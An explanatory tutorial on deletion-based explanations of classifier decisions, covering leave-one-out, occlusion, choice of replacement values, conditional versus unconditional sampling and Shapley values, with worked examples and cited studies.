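# Deletion-Based Explanations of Classifier Decisions: How to Run Them and What They Show

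## What a deletion test measures

A deletion-based explanation accounts for a single decision by a model. Someone removes part of the input, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. Suppose a model labels a photograph "dog" with a probability of 0.97, and the probability falls to 0.20 when a grey square covers the animal's head. The fall is evidence that the label depended on the head. In its simplest form, the method requires only the ability to run the model, and it works on images, text and tables.

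A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. It returns a number for each class, and the score is the number for the class under study. A feature is any unit of input that an investigator can remove, such as a pixel, an image patch, a word, or a column in a table. A mask assigns each feature 1 if it is kept, 0 if it is removed, and a value in between if it is partly removed, for instance by a light blur. Most classifiers accept only complete inputs, so the investigator usually has to replace a removed feature with something else, such as grey pixels or a special token.

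### One film review, one word at a time

The simplest deletion test is leave-one-out. The investigator removes one feature, records the drop in score, and puts the feature back before removing the next. A text of M words takes M+1 runs, one for the whole text and one for each removal. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) gives this count in an audit of language models that return a probability for each answer on a fixed list.

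In an example with invented scores, a classifier gives the review "Slow but wonderful and moving" a 0.95 probability of being positive. Removing "wonderful" corresponds to the mask (1, 1, 0, 1, 1), and the other removals follow the same pattern.

| Removed word | Probability of "positive" | Drop in probability | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.95 | | |
| slow | 0.99 | −0.04 | −1.65 |
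| but | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| wonderful | 0.70 | 0.25 | 2.10 |
| and | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| moving | 0.86 | 0.09 | 1.13 |

"Wonderful" has the largest drop. "Slow" has a negative drop because the score rises without it, so the word was evidence against the class. The five drops in probability add up to 0.32, which is not the score or any other meaningful total, because leave-one-out values do not divide a score into shares. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) prove for credit records that such values can add up to more or less than the evidence in the whole record.

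### Which number to read

The last column of the table depends on which class's score the investigator chooses to measure and on what scale. Explanations often omit these choices.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) measure the score of the class that the model predicts for the full input, and they keep to that class for every altered input. If they used the top class's score each time, a removal that turned a review from 0.90 positive to 0.90 negative would show no change. Other researchers measure the score of the correct class instead, so a rise after a removal means that the feature was misleading the model.

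A classifier's score for a class can be expressed as a logit, a probability or log-odds. A typical classifier first computes a raw number z for each class, called its logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula, p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k). The odds of a class are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. In a two-class model with a single output, the logit equals the log-odds, and many papers use the words interchangeably. With three or more classes, a class's logit and its log-odds generally differ.

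Changes in probability and log-odds differ most when a classifier is saturated, meaning that its probability is very close to 1. If a removal takes the score from 0.999 to 0.99, the probability drops by only 0.009. But the odds fall from 999:1 to 99:1, and the log-odds drop by 2.31, from 6.91 to 4.60. The total probability of the other classes grows tenfold. A removal from a different input that takes the score from 0.60 to 0.50 lowers the probability by 0.10, eleven times as much, but lowers the log-odds by only 0.41, less than a fifth as much. Which removal has the larger effect therefore depends on whether it is measured in probability or log-odds.

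Within a single input, the two scales disagree less than this suggests. Log-odds rise whenever probability rises, so both scales put the signed drops for one input and one class in the same order. The order can differ when drops are ranked by size, ignoring sign, as in many heatmaps. In the film review, "moving" ranks above "slow" on probability (0.09 against 0.04) but below it on log-odds (1.13 against 1.65). Averaging can also make the scales disagree. Sudjianto and Burakov describe a model whose log-odds are 0 or 4 with equal chance once a feature is missing. The average of the log-odds is 2, but averaging the two probabilities and then converting to log-odds gives 1.05.

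The raw logit can rank removals differently from probability and log-odds, even on one input. Suppose the logits for positive, neutral and negative are 4, 1 and 0, which makes the probability of "positive" 0.94. One removal lowers all three logits by 2. This halves the logit for "positive" but leaves the probabilities and log-odds unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Another removal raises only the neutral logit, from 1 to 3, which lowers the probability of "positive" to 0.72. The first removal therefore has the larger effect on the logit for "positive", while the second has the larger effect on its probability and log-odds.

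There is some experimental evidence that the choice between log-odds and probability affects results. Delaunay planted known rules in the instructions of decision models and tested whether an attribution method, which averages over many group removals and produces one number per feature, could recover the interactions between the triggers. For "A or B" rules, where either trigger alone pushes the model towards certainty, the method recovered 89 to 100 per cent of the interactions in log-odds and 57 to 82 per cent in probabilities. For "A and B" rules, the two scales performed comparably. Log-odds are therefore the safer scale for a saturated classifier. Most users still see and act on probabilities, though, and both scales are easy to report, with the values before and after removal.

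### From patches to words

Researchers have reinvented the idea several times. In 2008, Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko defined a feature value's contribution as the difference between the model's original prediction and its average prediction as that feature varies.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus applied the test to image networks to find out whether a network locates the object in a picture or relies on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image, ran the network at each position and mapped the probability of the correct class. This is leave-one-out with patches as features, and it is called occlusion when used on images. In one picture, covering a dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the network's top label became "tennis ball" when a ball was still visible. In another, the strongest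 internal feature responded to the lettering on a car, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel.

The map also depends on the size of the square. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper on a different way of making heatmaps, Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. They also found that covering some regions raised the score for "tiger cat", and suggested that these regions may hold evidence for a competing class.

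Occlusion covers one place at a time, whereas Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, removed parts of a picture cumulatively. They divided a picture of a scene into segments and repeatedly removed the one whose loss lowered the correct class's score least, until the network misclassified the picture. The segments left just before that point were roughly the minimum the network needed. When people had outlined the segments by hand, the bed remained in 87 per cent of bedrooms, the wall in 28 per cent and the window in 21 per cent. The bookcase remained in 96 per cent of bookstores. The network had been trained only on scene labels, so this was good evidence that it relied on particular objects to tell scenes apart. However, the search was greedy, so it may have removed segments that seemed dispensable at one step but mattered in combinations it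 never tried.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the test to language by erasing single words from film reviews and measuring the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct sentiment label. Words such as "masterpiece" and "dreadful" scored highest. The negative scores, where erasing a word improved the prediction, were more informative. "Bonehead" had a negative score in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a favourable remark in which the model treated the word as criticism. Because they scored the correct label rather than the predicted one, they could use negative scores to find the model's mistakes. They also trained a search procedure to find the fewest words whose removal flips the decision. Leave-one-out on words is still in use a decade later, and Delaunay's audit runs it on models released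 in autumn 2026.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, found both image methods too approximate because neither properly accounted for removing or keeping several regions together. They replaced the sliding square and the greedy loop with an optimisation over the whole mask, which they called the deletion game. It searches for the smallest removal that makes the score fall sharply.

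### Three choices behind every method

These procedures are more alike than they look. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 explanation methods by three choices: how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they examine, and how they summarise each feature's influence. The image methods above fit the scheme as follows.

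| Method | How it removes features | Behaviour examined | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | sets them to zero | score for one input | drop for each patch |
| Zhou and colleagues | extends neighbouring pixel values | score for one input | small set that keeps the score high |
| Fong and Vedaldi | blurs them | score for one input | small removal that makes the score low |

Occluding part of an image by setting its pixels to zero can be the same as covering it with grey, because image networks commonly take pixel values with the average subtracted, and zero then displays as a flat grey.

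The behaviour measured can be the model's score for one input, its error on the correct answer, or its average error over a whole dataset. The last of these describes the model in general and doesn't explain any particular decision. The summary can also be an average over many groups of removed features, as with Shapley values. The three choices are independent. In the longer version of the work, *Explaining by Removing* (2020), Covert and colleagues combined them in different ways to build and compare more than 60 new methods. Reporting a deletion result without stating all three choices leaves the test underspecified, and two people who disagree about an explanation may simply have chosen differently.

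The same work connects removal to the "method of difference", which the philosopher John Stuart Mill described in the nineteenth century as a way to find causes. Mill compared two cases that differ in only one circumstance. If the outcome occurs in only one of them, that circumstance is the cause or part of it. Psychologists call the everyday version a subtractive counterfactual, as when someone wonders whether a crash would have happened without the detour. Covert and colleagues stress that removal identifies causes of the model's output. A credit model's score could drop when someone removes an applicant's debts, whether or not debt causes default.

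Deletion tests are weakest on the condition that Mill's method depends on, that the two cases differ in only one respect. Deleting a word rarely changes just one thing. Without "wonderful", the film review becomes "Slow but and moving", which contains less praise but is also ungrammatical. A drop in score could come from either change.

### Needed or enough

Saying that a part of the input mattered can mean that it was necessary, so the score falls without it, or that it was sufficient, so the score stays high with that part alone. An investigator tests necessity by removing only that part, and sufficiency by removing everything else.

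DeYoung and colleagues introduced two formulas for measuring this in 2020. For a set of words R in a text x with score s, comprehensiveness is s(x) − s(x without R), and a high value means the score depended on R. Sufficiency is s(x) − s(R alone), and a low value means R alone is enough to produce the score. Suppose the film classifier gives 0.90 to "wonderful" alone and 0.93 to "moving" alone.

| Word | Drop when removed | Drop when kept alone |
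|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| moving | 0.09 | 0.02 |

"Wonderful" is more necessary to the classifier's decision, while "moving" is closer to being sufficient. Neither measure is wrong, but Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two can rank explanations in opposite orders, so the choice of measure partly determines which explanation ranks higher.

The difference is starker for the decision itself. Suppose the classifier calls a review positive when its score is above 0.5. The score is 0.70 without "wonderful" and 0.86 without "moving", so the decision survives either deletion and neither word is necessary. Yet each word alone is a sufficient subset, a set of features that preserves the decision when all the others are deleted. Delaunay gives a similar medical case, in which a patient's notes contain two warning signs and either would trigger an "immediate" triage decision without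 the other. Leave-one-out can assign almost no importance to both signs. A word can also be necessary but not sufficient. For example, a classifier may call the review "Not bad" positive only when both words are present.

Even careful writers confuse necessity with sufficiency. Fong and Vedaldi clearly distinguish their deletion game from a "preservation game", which looks for the smallest part of the input that keeps the score high on its own. Yet they describe parts found with the deletion game, including the face of a Pekinese dog and the upper half of a truck, as "minimally sufficient". Blurring the face made the score collapse, which is evidence that the face was necessary. Showing that it was sufficient would require a separate test of whether the face alone keeps the label.

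### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation is faithful when it matches how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it. Lenders face a similar problem because US law requires them to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and, as Shanklin and colleagues argue, those must be the reasons the model's decision was based on.

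Almost anyone would agree with highlighting "wonderful" in the film review, which makes the explanation plausible. It would be just as plausible if removing "wonderful" left the score unchanged and removing "but" moved it to 0.30. The evidence that the explanation is faithful is the measured drop in the score when "wonderful" is removed.

How much that evidence shows depends on the definition of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg define it as accuracy about the model's "true reasoning process", whereas Shanklin and colleagues define it as accuracy about the model's behaviour on a particular input. A deletion test shows behaviour, that is, how the output changes with the input, but not the steps in between. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore concludes that researchers can assess faithfulness to the process only through proxies,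 each with its own assumptions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, likewise finds that several measures are in use and that they are not equivalent.

Fong and Vedaldi make the term testable by treating an explanation as a rule that predicts how the model will respond to certain inputs. They measure its faithfulness by how often the prediction fails. For example, "The label depends on the dog's head" predicts that the score will fall when something covers the head, and the next run could show that this is wrong. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) keeps this requirement of agreement with observed effects and adds a second: the model's training must have prepared it for the altered inputs. A classifier trained only on complete reviews does not meet the second requirement on "Slow but and moving", even if the drop in its score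 is measured exactly.

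## Choosing what replaces the removed input

Most classifiers accept only complete inputs, so deleting part of an input usually means replacing it with something else. The drop in score then measures the effect of swapping the original content for that replacement. Covering a dog's head with a grey square and painting lawn over it can produce different drops without either being wrong, because the two tests measure different changes to the image.

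Covert and colleagues propose that a substitution counts as a removal only if the resulting output depends on nothing but the kept features. For example, if two photographs differ only inside one patch, removing that patch should make them identical, so they get the same score. Covering the patch with a grey square meets this standard, but some popular replacements do not.

### Flat colours, averages, blur and noise

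Replacing the deleted patch with a constant colour takes the least computation, since each deletion needs only one run of the model. It also gives the same result every time and leaves nothing of the original patch. But the colour can be evidence for a class, and the altered picture may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data.

Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026), in *POMELO*, measured both problems on a network that classifies small portraits by hair colour. They hid random segments of 5,000 portraits in several ways, then scored how far the altered images were from ordinary portraits, using the internal features of a network trained on the same collection.

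| Images | Out-of-distribution score |
|---|---|
| Untouched portraits | 413 |
| Segments filled in by a generative model | 418 |
| Segments set to their own average colour | 423 |
| Segments blurred | 496 |
| Segments greyed out | 611 |
| Unrelated photographs from another dataset | 640 |
| Segments blacked out | 717 |
| Pure noise | 1,388 |

By this measure, a portrait with black patches is stranger than a photograph that is not a portrait. The black patches also pushed predictions towards "black hair", a systematic shift known as missingness bias. If blacking out part of a blond person's hair lowers the score for "blond", the drop reflects both the loss of blond hair and the addition of something that resembles black hair.

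Replacing a segment with its average colour looks much better in the table, partly because it leaves the classifier much of the evidence that the test was supposed to remove. For example, a segment of blond hair set to its own average colour is still blond. Ademi and colleagues point out that a method could stay perfectly in distribution by returning the original image.

Replacing a feature with its average over the whole dataset erases the original value. According to Covert and colleagues, this is justified when the features are independent and the model is linear, because a linear model's output for the average input equals the average of its outputs. Deep networks applied to photographs satisfy neither condition. In a table, the average can also be a value that no record contains, such as 0.4 in a column that holds only 0 and 1.

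One reason to use blur in the deletion game is that it avoids the hard edges of a coloured square. Blur removes fine detail such as fur or lettering, but a blurred mountain is still recognisable. Because the blurred patch still depends on the original pixels, blur fails Covert and colleagues' standard. If the score stays high, the patch may have been unimportant or the blur may have been too weak.

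Random noise destroys detail without replacing it with a single colour, and an investigator can repeat the test with fresh noise. However, noise adds its own texture, and details of the settings determine whether it deletes anything. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) added weak noise to standardised pixel values, where zero is the average colour, and then clipped the results to between 0 and 1. The clipping turned every darker-than-average pixel into the average colour and had more effect than the noise. The paper acknowledges that this made the test a partial occlusion.

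### Taking a word out of a text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One way to remove a token is to replace it with a special token, such as the one that pads short texts to a standard length. This keeps the other tokens in position, but the classifier may react to the special token itself. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rated positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with the padding token lowered this to 0.890, although the comma has no bearing on the reviewer's opinion of the film. The token that stands for an unknown word has similar problems. A third option is the mask token, which some language models learn to fill in during their initial training, but it normally doesn't appear when such a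 model is trained further as a classifier.

Shortening the text requires no special tokens, so it works on any model that accepts text, including one that the investigator can reach only through a web service. But it shifts the positions of later words, can break the grammar, and sometimes changes the meaning. For example, deleting "hardly" from "hardly a masterpiece" leaves "a masterpiece", which is fluent praise. The score then rises because the review's meaning has changed.

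A third option is to block attention. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, attention is the step that updates each token's representation using information from the other tokens. An investigator can set the attention weight on the removed token to zero in every layer, so that no information passes from it to the others. This needs no substitute word and leaves the other tokens in their positions. But it requires access to the model's internals, and a model that has only had padding masked at the end of a text may behave oddly when a token in the middle is masked. Peter Hase and colleagues have compared several of these text replacements directly.

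Noise can also be added to text, by changing a token's embedding, the list of numbers with which the model represents it. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) searches for the most noise that each token can take before the model's predicted next token changes. It then applies the smallest of these amounts to each token in turn and records the drop in probability. On six language models and three tasks, the resulting attributions always scored higher for faithfulness than those from leave-one-out. However, the scoring procedure blanks out parts of embeddings, so it may favour a method that also disturbs embeddings. A more basic problem is that noise too weak to change the prediction leaves much of the word in place, so the method measures how sensitive the output is to a word rather than what the model would predict without it.

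### Sampling with or without regard to the rest

Each method so far replaces the removed input with a single substitute. In sampling, the investigator draws many values for the removed feature from real data, runs the model on each and averages the outputs. To test the effect of a credit applicant's income, for example, the investigator would substitute other applicants' incomes. The result then doesn't depend on a single arbitrary value, but the model has to be run more times.

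The disagreement is over which values to draw. In unconditional sampling, also called marginal or interventional sampling, they come from the whole dataset, whatever the kept features are. In conditional sampling, they come only from cases that fit the kept features. If f is the model's output and v a possible value of the removed feature, the two averages are:

- unconditional: Σ_v p(v) · f(kept features, v)
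- conditional: Σ_v p(v | kept features) · f(kept features, v)

When features are independent, conditional and unconditional sampling are the same. Otherwise, unconditional sampling can produce impossible cases, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. Drawing several removed features from the same record preserves the relations among them but not their relations with the kept features.

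A small example, adapted from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), shows how much the answers can differ. A model has two inputs and returns the first, so f(x1, x2) = x1. In the data, the inputs are either both +1 or both −1, with equal probability. The case to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1.

| Removed | Unconditional average | Drop | Conditional average | Drop |
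|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With unconditional sampling, removing x1 means replacing it with +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so the average output is 0 and the drop is 1. Removing x2 changes nothing because the model ignores it. With conditional sampling, the kept x2 = 1 implies that x1 = 1, so sampling restores the original value of x1 and the drop is 0. The drop from removing x2 is also 0.

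The unconditional result shows which input the model's calculation uses. The conditional result measures how much the expected output would change if one input were hidden and the other were visible. That change is zero for both inputs because each reveals the other, so the zero for x1 does not prove that the model ignores x1.

### The case for conditional sampling

Covert and colleagues start from the premise that a classifier's output is meant to be the probability of a class given the input. A score computed from part of the input should then be the probability of the class given that part. By the laws of probability, this must equal the average of the class probabilities for all complete inputs, each weighted by how likely that input is given the kept features. This is the conditional formula above, and they prove that it is the only way to extend a model to partial inputs that is consistent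 with a given distribution of data. A constant replacement satisfies these laws only for an imaginary dataset in which the removed feature always has that constant value.

If the classifier is also as accurate as the data allow, its score after a conditional removal is the best possible prediction from the remaining inputs. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested this connection on a model that predicted LSD use from ten yes-or-no survey answers about other drugs. They trained 1,024 further models, one for every subset of the answers, to measure how much accuracy each answer added. The results agreed with the original model's conditional attributions but not with its unconditional ones.

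They also argue, more practically, that a model's behaviour on impossible inputs is untested and may be erratic. They built a dataset of 10,000 records with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden value, which was either 0 or 1. In 1 per cent of the records, the first five features were instead readings of the opposite value, and a model learned to flag these records as outliers with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation should therefore give those five features the five highest attributions. Unconditional sampling failed to do so for about a quarter of the outliers when the readings had little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional sampling had a far lower error rate. Unconditional sampling failed because it mixed features from different records, which created new outliers that the model then flagged. An outlier detector is the least favourable case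 for such mixing, because it is designed to detect strange combinations.

Frye and colleagues also showed how a model's owner could hide its use of a sensitive attribute. They trained a network to predict from US census records whether someone earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for any change in output when only the person's sex changed. The retrained network agreed with the original on 98.5 per cent of cases and was equally accurate. Its unconditional attribution for sex fell to zero, but the conditional attributions for the two networks remained similar. Other columns can stand in for sex, since the census file records whether someone is a husband or a wife.

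### The case for unconditional sampling

Janzing and colleagues instead treat the model as a device whose inputs cause its output, and they hold that an explanation should identify which inputs caused it. Income and education are connected in the world, but the numbers typed into a credit model can be changed one at a time. To find the effect of one input, an investigator should set that input and draw the others from their usual distribution, whatever value was set. This method, called unconditional sampling, requires no theory of how income and education influence each other.

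Janzing and colleagues argue that conditional sampling fails a basic requirement, that a feature the model doesn't use should get no credit. The failure appears when attributions average over several removals, as Shapley values do. In the example above, adding x2 contributes 1 when x1 is absent and 0 when x1 is present, so x2 has a conditional Shapley value of 0.5, half the total credit, even though the model doesn't use it. SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values, was designed to sample conditionally but used unconditional sampling as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that this approximation is the right quantity to compute.

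They supported this with linear models, where they could calculate each input's contribution exactly by multiplying its coefficient by its distance from its average. Unconditional sampling came closer to these values on both artificial data and smartphone sensor readings. This confirms that unconditional sampling recovers the workings of a linear formula, but it does not settle the dispute, because the formula for the correct contributions already leaves out correlations between inputs. Linear models also behave predictably on impossible inputs, and Frye and colleagues doubt that neural networks do.

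In the census experiment, the value of zero for sex accurately reflects how little the second network responds to that column, while the conditional value reflects how the network's predictions relate to sex overall, including through correlated features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a debate over this indirect influence. Some researchers want a feature to receive credit for influence through its correlates, and others find that paradoxical. The paper concludes that both choices have serious drawbacks, since conditional sampling needs an additional model of how the features relate and unconditional sampling leaves the data distribution.

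The two sides disagree less than their strongest statements suggest. Covert and colleagues accept that conditional sampling can make an unused feature look important, and that other methods may suit users who care about the model's mechanism. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds an option for people who know something about the causal relationships in the data. Its method sets the values of the chosen features and credits them with both their direct effect on the prediction and their indirect effect through other features. For ordinary deletion tests, it is sensible to treat the two sides' methods as measuring different quantities, and an investigator who suspects a hidden proxy should compute both.

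### Conditional sampling on images and text

Conditional sampling is difficult in practice because almost no two photographs or sentences share the same kept part. There are usually no matching records to draw from, so a model has to generate the missing values.

*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) uses a method called prediction difference analysis, which replaces the removed pixels with samples from a simple statistical model of image patches. The method slides a 10-by-10-pixel window across the image. At each position, the model generates ten new contents for the window based on the two-pixel border around it. The method runs the network on all ten versions and averages the probabilities. The window's relevance is the resulting drop in log-odds, and each pixel's relevance is the average over the windows that contain it. A 224-by-224-pixel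 image has 46,225 window positions, so the analysis takes more than 460,000 runs. On the hardware of the time, one image took 20 to 70 minutes, depending on the network.

For comparison, Zintgraf and colleagues also filled the window with the same area of other photographs, which is unconditional sampling. The conditional maps concentrated more on the object, while the unconditional ones marked many pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours, for instance on a saxophone. The evidence for this difference is a visual comparison of a few images, but Zintgraf and colleagues explain that it also follows from the method. With conditional sampling, a pixel scores highly only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict from its surroundings. A smooth stretch of brass can therefore score near zero even if the network relies on it.

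Kim and colleagues brought the idea to text as input marginalisation. To remove a word, they use BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks, to estimate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to appear in that position. They run the classifier with each token substituted for the word, average the outputs weighted by these likelihoods, and compare the average with the original score in log-odds. For example, replacing a comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun" with "a" leaves the probability of "positive" at 0.977. Replacing it with "not" lowers the probability to 0.457, but "not" is much less likely to appear there, so it gets less weight.

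The full vocabulary has 30,522 tokens. Skipping candidates with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 left 791 on average and produced almost identical attributions (correlation 0.9999). A 20-token review still needs about 16,000 runs, compared with 21 for plain leave-one-out.

Kim and colleagues compared input marginalisation with padding-token replacement on classifiers of film reviews. Across 500 explanations, the average attribution for words that people had tagged as neutral was 0.053 with input marginalisation and 0.175 with the padding token. Of the words tagged as positive, 72 per cent were among the ten highest-scoring tokens with input marginalisation, compared with 64 per cent with the padding token. These results show better agreement with human judgement, which is a measure of plausibility. To test faithfulness, they replaced the highest-ranked tokens one after another and measured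 the area under the curve of the falling score, where lower is better. The area was 0.497 for input marginalisation and 0.528 for the padding token. But this test favoured input marginalisation, because BERT supplied the replacements both in the test and when input marginalisation ranked the tokens.

The explanations also depended on BERT. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, without changing the classifier, the attribution for "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that for "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. Some of the original attribution therefore reflected BERT's poor fit to film reviews rather than the classifier's behavior.

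Using a good language model to choose the replacement creates a subtler problem. If "wonderful" is removed from "Slow but wonderful and moving", the model will probably fill the gap with other words of praise, because "but" and "moving" make them likely. The classifier's score may then hardly fall, and "wonderful" will look unimportant even if the classifier responds strongly to it.

### Filling the gap with a generated picture

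For images, generative inpainting is now used in place of Zintgraf and colleagues' patch model. An image generator takes the picture with a region masked out and fills that region with something plausible. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), Agarwal and Nguyen built an early inpainter into three existing attribution methods and reported more plausible altered images and more accurate maps on two large photograph collections. FIDO, a successor to the deletion game, also uses generated fills.

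In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a detector of harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. They took the 44 test images in which it found seals with a confidence of at least 0.40, and used the image generator Stable Diffusion to paint ice or water over the animals. The detector then found nothing in 36 of the 44 images. They also pasted the original seals onto 15 generated backgrounds, including offices and cityscapes. The detector failed to find the seals in only 42 of these 660 composites (6.4 per cent).

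Together, the two tests are good evidence that the detector responds to the animals and not to the ice around them. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues also attribute the detections to the seals' fine-grained shape. Removing whole animals cannot show this, because colour and texture disappear along with shape. The main results do not compare the realistic filling with a grey or blurred version, so they do not show how much the filling changed the outcome.

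The same study showed weaknesses in generated replacements. When the researchers asked for boats in place of seals, only 20 of the 44 edits contained a convincing boat, and the detector labelled half of those as seals. In two replacements that looked alike to people, the detector found nothing in one and made a detection with a confidence of 0.45 in the other. Each generated fill is one of many possible fills, so a conclusion based on a single fill may not hold for another.

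*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports further limits. Its method steers Stable Diffusion towards the classifier's second-choice class, but filling more than half of the picture often just added another object. The generator also renders some fine-grained classes badly. Because it handles scattered single pixels poorly, the method works with patches 16 pixels wide.

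Generated fills are also slow. Ademi and colleagues needed about 2 seconds to make 1,000 altered portraits with simple replacements and about 35 seconds with a diffusion model. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) uses inpainting to look for backdoor triggers, which are patterns that an attacker has trained a classifier to respond to. It repaints one segment at a time and checks whether the prediction changes. It uses Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, for large images but a simpler fill for small ones, because diffusion adds computing time with little benefit there. Inpainting suits this task because a generator that wasn't trained on the trigger is unlikely to paint it back in.

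### Matching the replacement to the purpose

| Purpose | Replacement to start with |
|---|---|
| Finding which columns of a table a model's calculation uses | Unconditional samples from real records |
| Checking whether decisions track a sensitive attribute through other columns | Conditional samples, reported beside unconditional ones |
| Screening many images quickly | Blur and a flat colour, trusting only regions on which they agree |
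| Testing whether an object or its background drives a label | Several generated fills per image, each inspected by eye |
| Testing words in a classifier whose internals are open | Likely substitute words, checked against blocked attention |
| Testing a language model through a web service | Cutting the text, checked against a neutral passage of similar length |

Anyone who trains the model can improve on the options in the table by hiding random features behind a fixed marker, such as zero, during training and using the same marker in the deletion test. The model then learns to treat the marker as a missing value. Covert and colleagues prove that an ideally trained model of this kind gives the same scores as exact conditional sampling. Like conditional sampling, the method is therefore unsuitable for finding out which of two interchangeable inputs the model uses.

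Any single replacement can mislead, so an important result is worth checking with a second replacement that fails in a different way. A grey square may introduce false evidence, and an inpainter may restore the evidence that was removed, so the finding that a region matters is much safer if it holds under both. Agreement with a test that used the same replacement is weaker evidence, since Ademi and colleagues found that each replacement scored best when they also used it for the evaluation.

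*Local Additive Feature Attribution* asks researchers who publish Shapley values to state which kind of sampling they used. Researchers who publish any deletion result should likewise state which kind of replacement they used, the colour, blur width or generator, the number of draws, and the spread of scores between draws.

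## Removing one feature, a group, or an average over groups

Leave-one-out can miss a feature that matters or count one effect twice, as two cases with invented scores show. In both, a spam filter scores an email that contains two suspicious items, A and B. In the OR case, the score is 0.9 if either item is present and 0.1 otherwise. In the AND case, the score is 0.9 if both are present and 0.1 otherwise.

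| Items kept | Score, OR case | Score, AND case |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the OR case, as with the two warning signs in Delaunay's triage example, removing either feature alone leaves the score unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 0.8. In the AND case, removing either feature alone lowers the score by 0.8. These two drops add up to 1.6, twice the drop from removing both.

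To detect either problem, the investigator removes both features together in one extra run and compares the drop with the sum of the single drops. A larger joint drop means the features can substitute for each other, and a smaller one means they depend on each other. The comparison is less reliable with more than two features, because redundancy in one pair can offset dependence in another.

Real systems show the same pattern. *ModelLens* (2026) describes a system that recommends machine-learning models for a task, using each model's name and a written description among its inputs. Either input helped a good deal without the other, but adding the second helped much less. An average over many groups of inputs revealed this overlap, which leave-one-out had obscured. The analysis measured the system's overall performance, but the same arithmetic applies to a single decision.

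### Shapley values, step by step

The best-known average over groups is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a payoff among the players of a cooperative game. For a classifier, the calculation starts with every feature removed from the input and restores the features one at a time in some order. Each feature is credited with the change in score when it is restored. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

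Suppose the spam filter gives 0.9 to an email that contains a link and at least one of the words "urgent" and "prize", and 0.1 to any other email. If an email has all three features, they can be removed in six different orders.

| Order of restoring | Feature that raises the score by 0.8 |
|---|---|
| link, urgent, prize | urgent |
| link, prize, urgent | prize |
| urgent, link, prize | link |
| urgent, prize, link | link |
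| prize, link, urgent | link |
| prize, urgent, link | link |

The link gets the credit in four orders out of six, so its Shapley value is 4/6 × 0.8 = 0.53. Each word gets 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.13. The three values add up to 0.8, the difference between the intact email and the empty one. Leave-one-out would give 0.8 to the link and nothing to either word.

The same calculation can run over groups instead of orders. Let v(T) be the score when only the features in group T are kept, n the number of features and t the size of T. In the notation of Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, the Shapley value of feature i is

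φ_i = Σ_T w_t · [v(T with i) − v(T)], where w_t = 1 / (n · C(n−1, t)).

The sum covers every group T that leaves out i, and C(n−1, t) is the number of such groups of size t. For "urgent", only the group containing just the link produces a change, and its weight is 1/(3 × 2) = 1/6. A related measure, the Banzhaf value, gives every group the same weight, 1/2^(n−1). It assigns 0.6 to the link and 0.2 to each word, and these values add up to 1.0 rather than the drop of 0.8.

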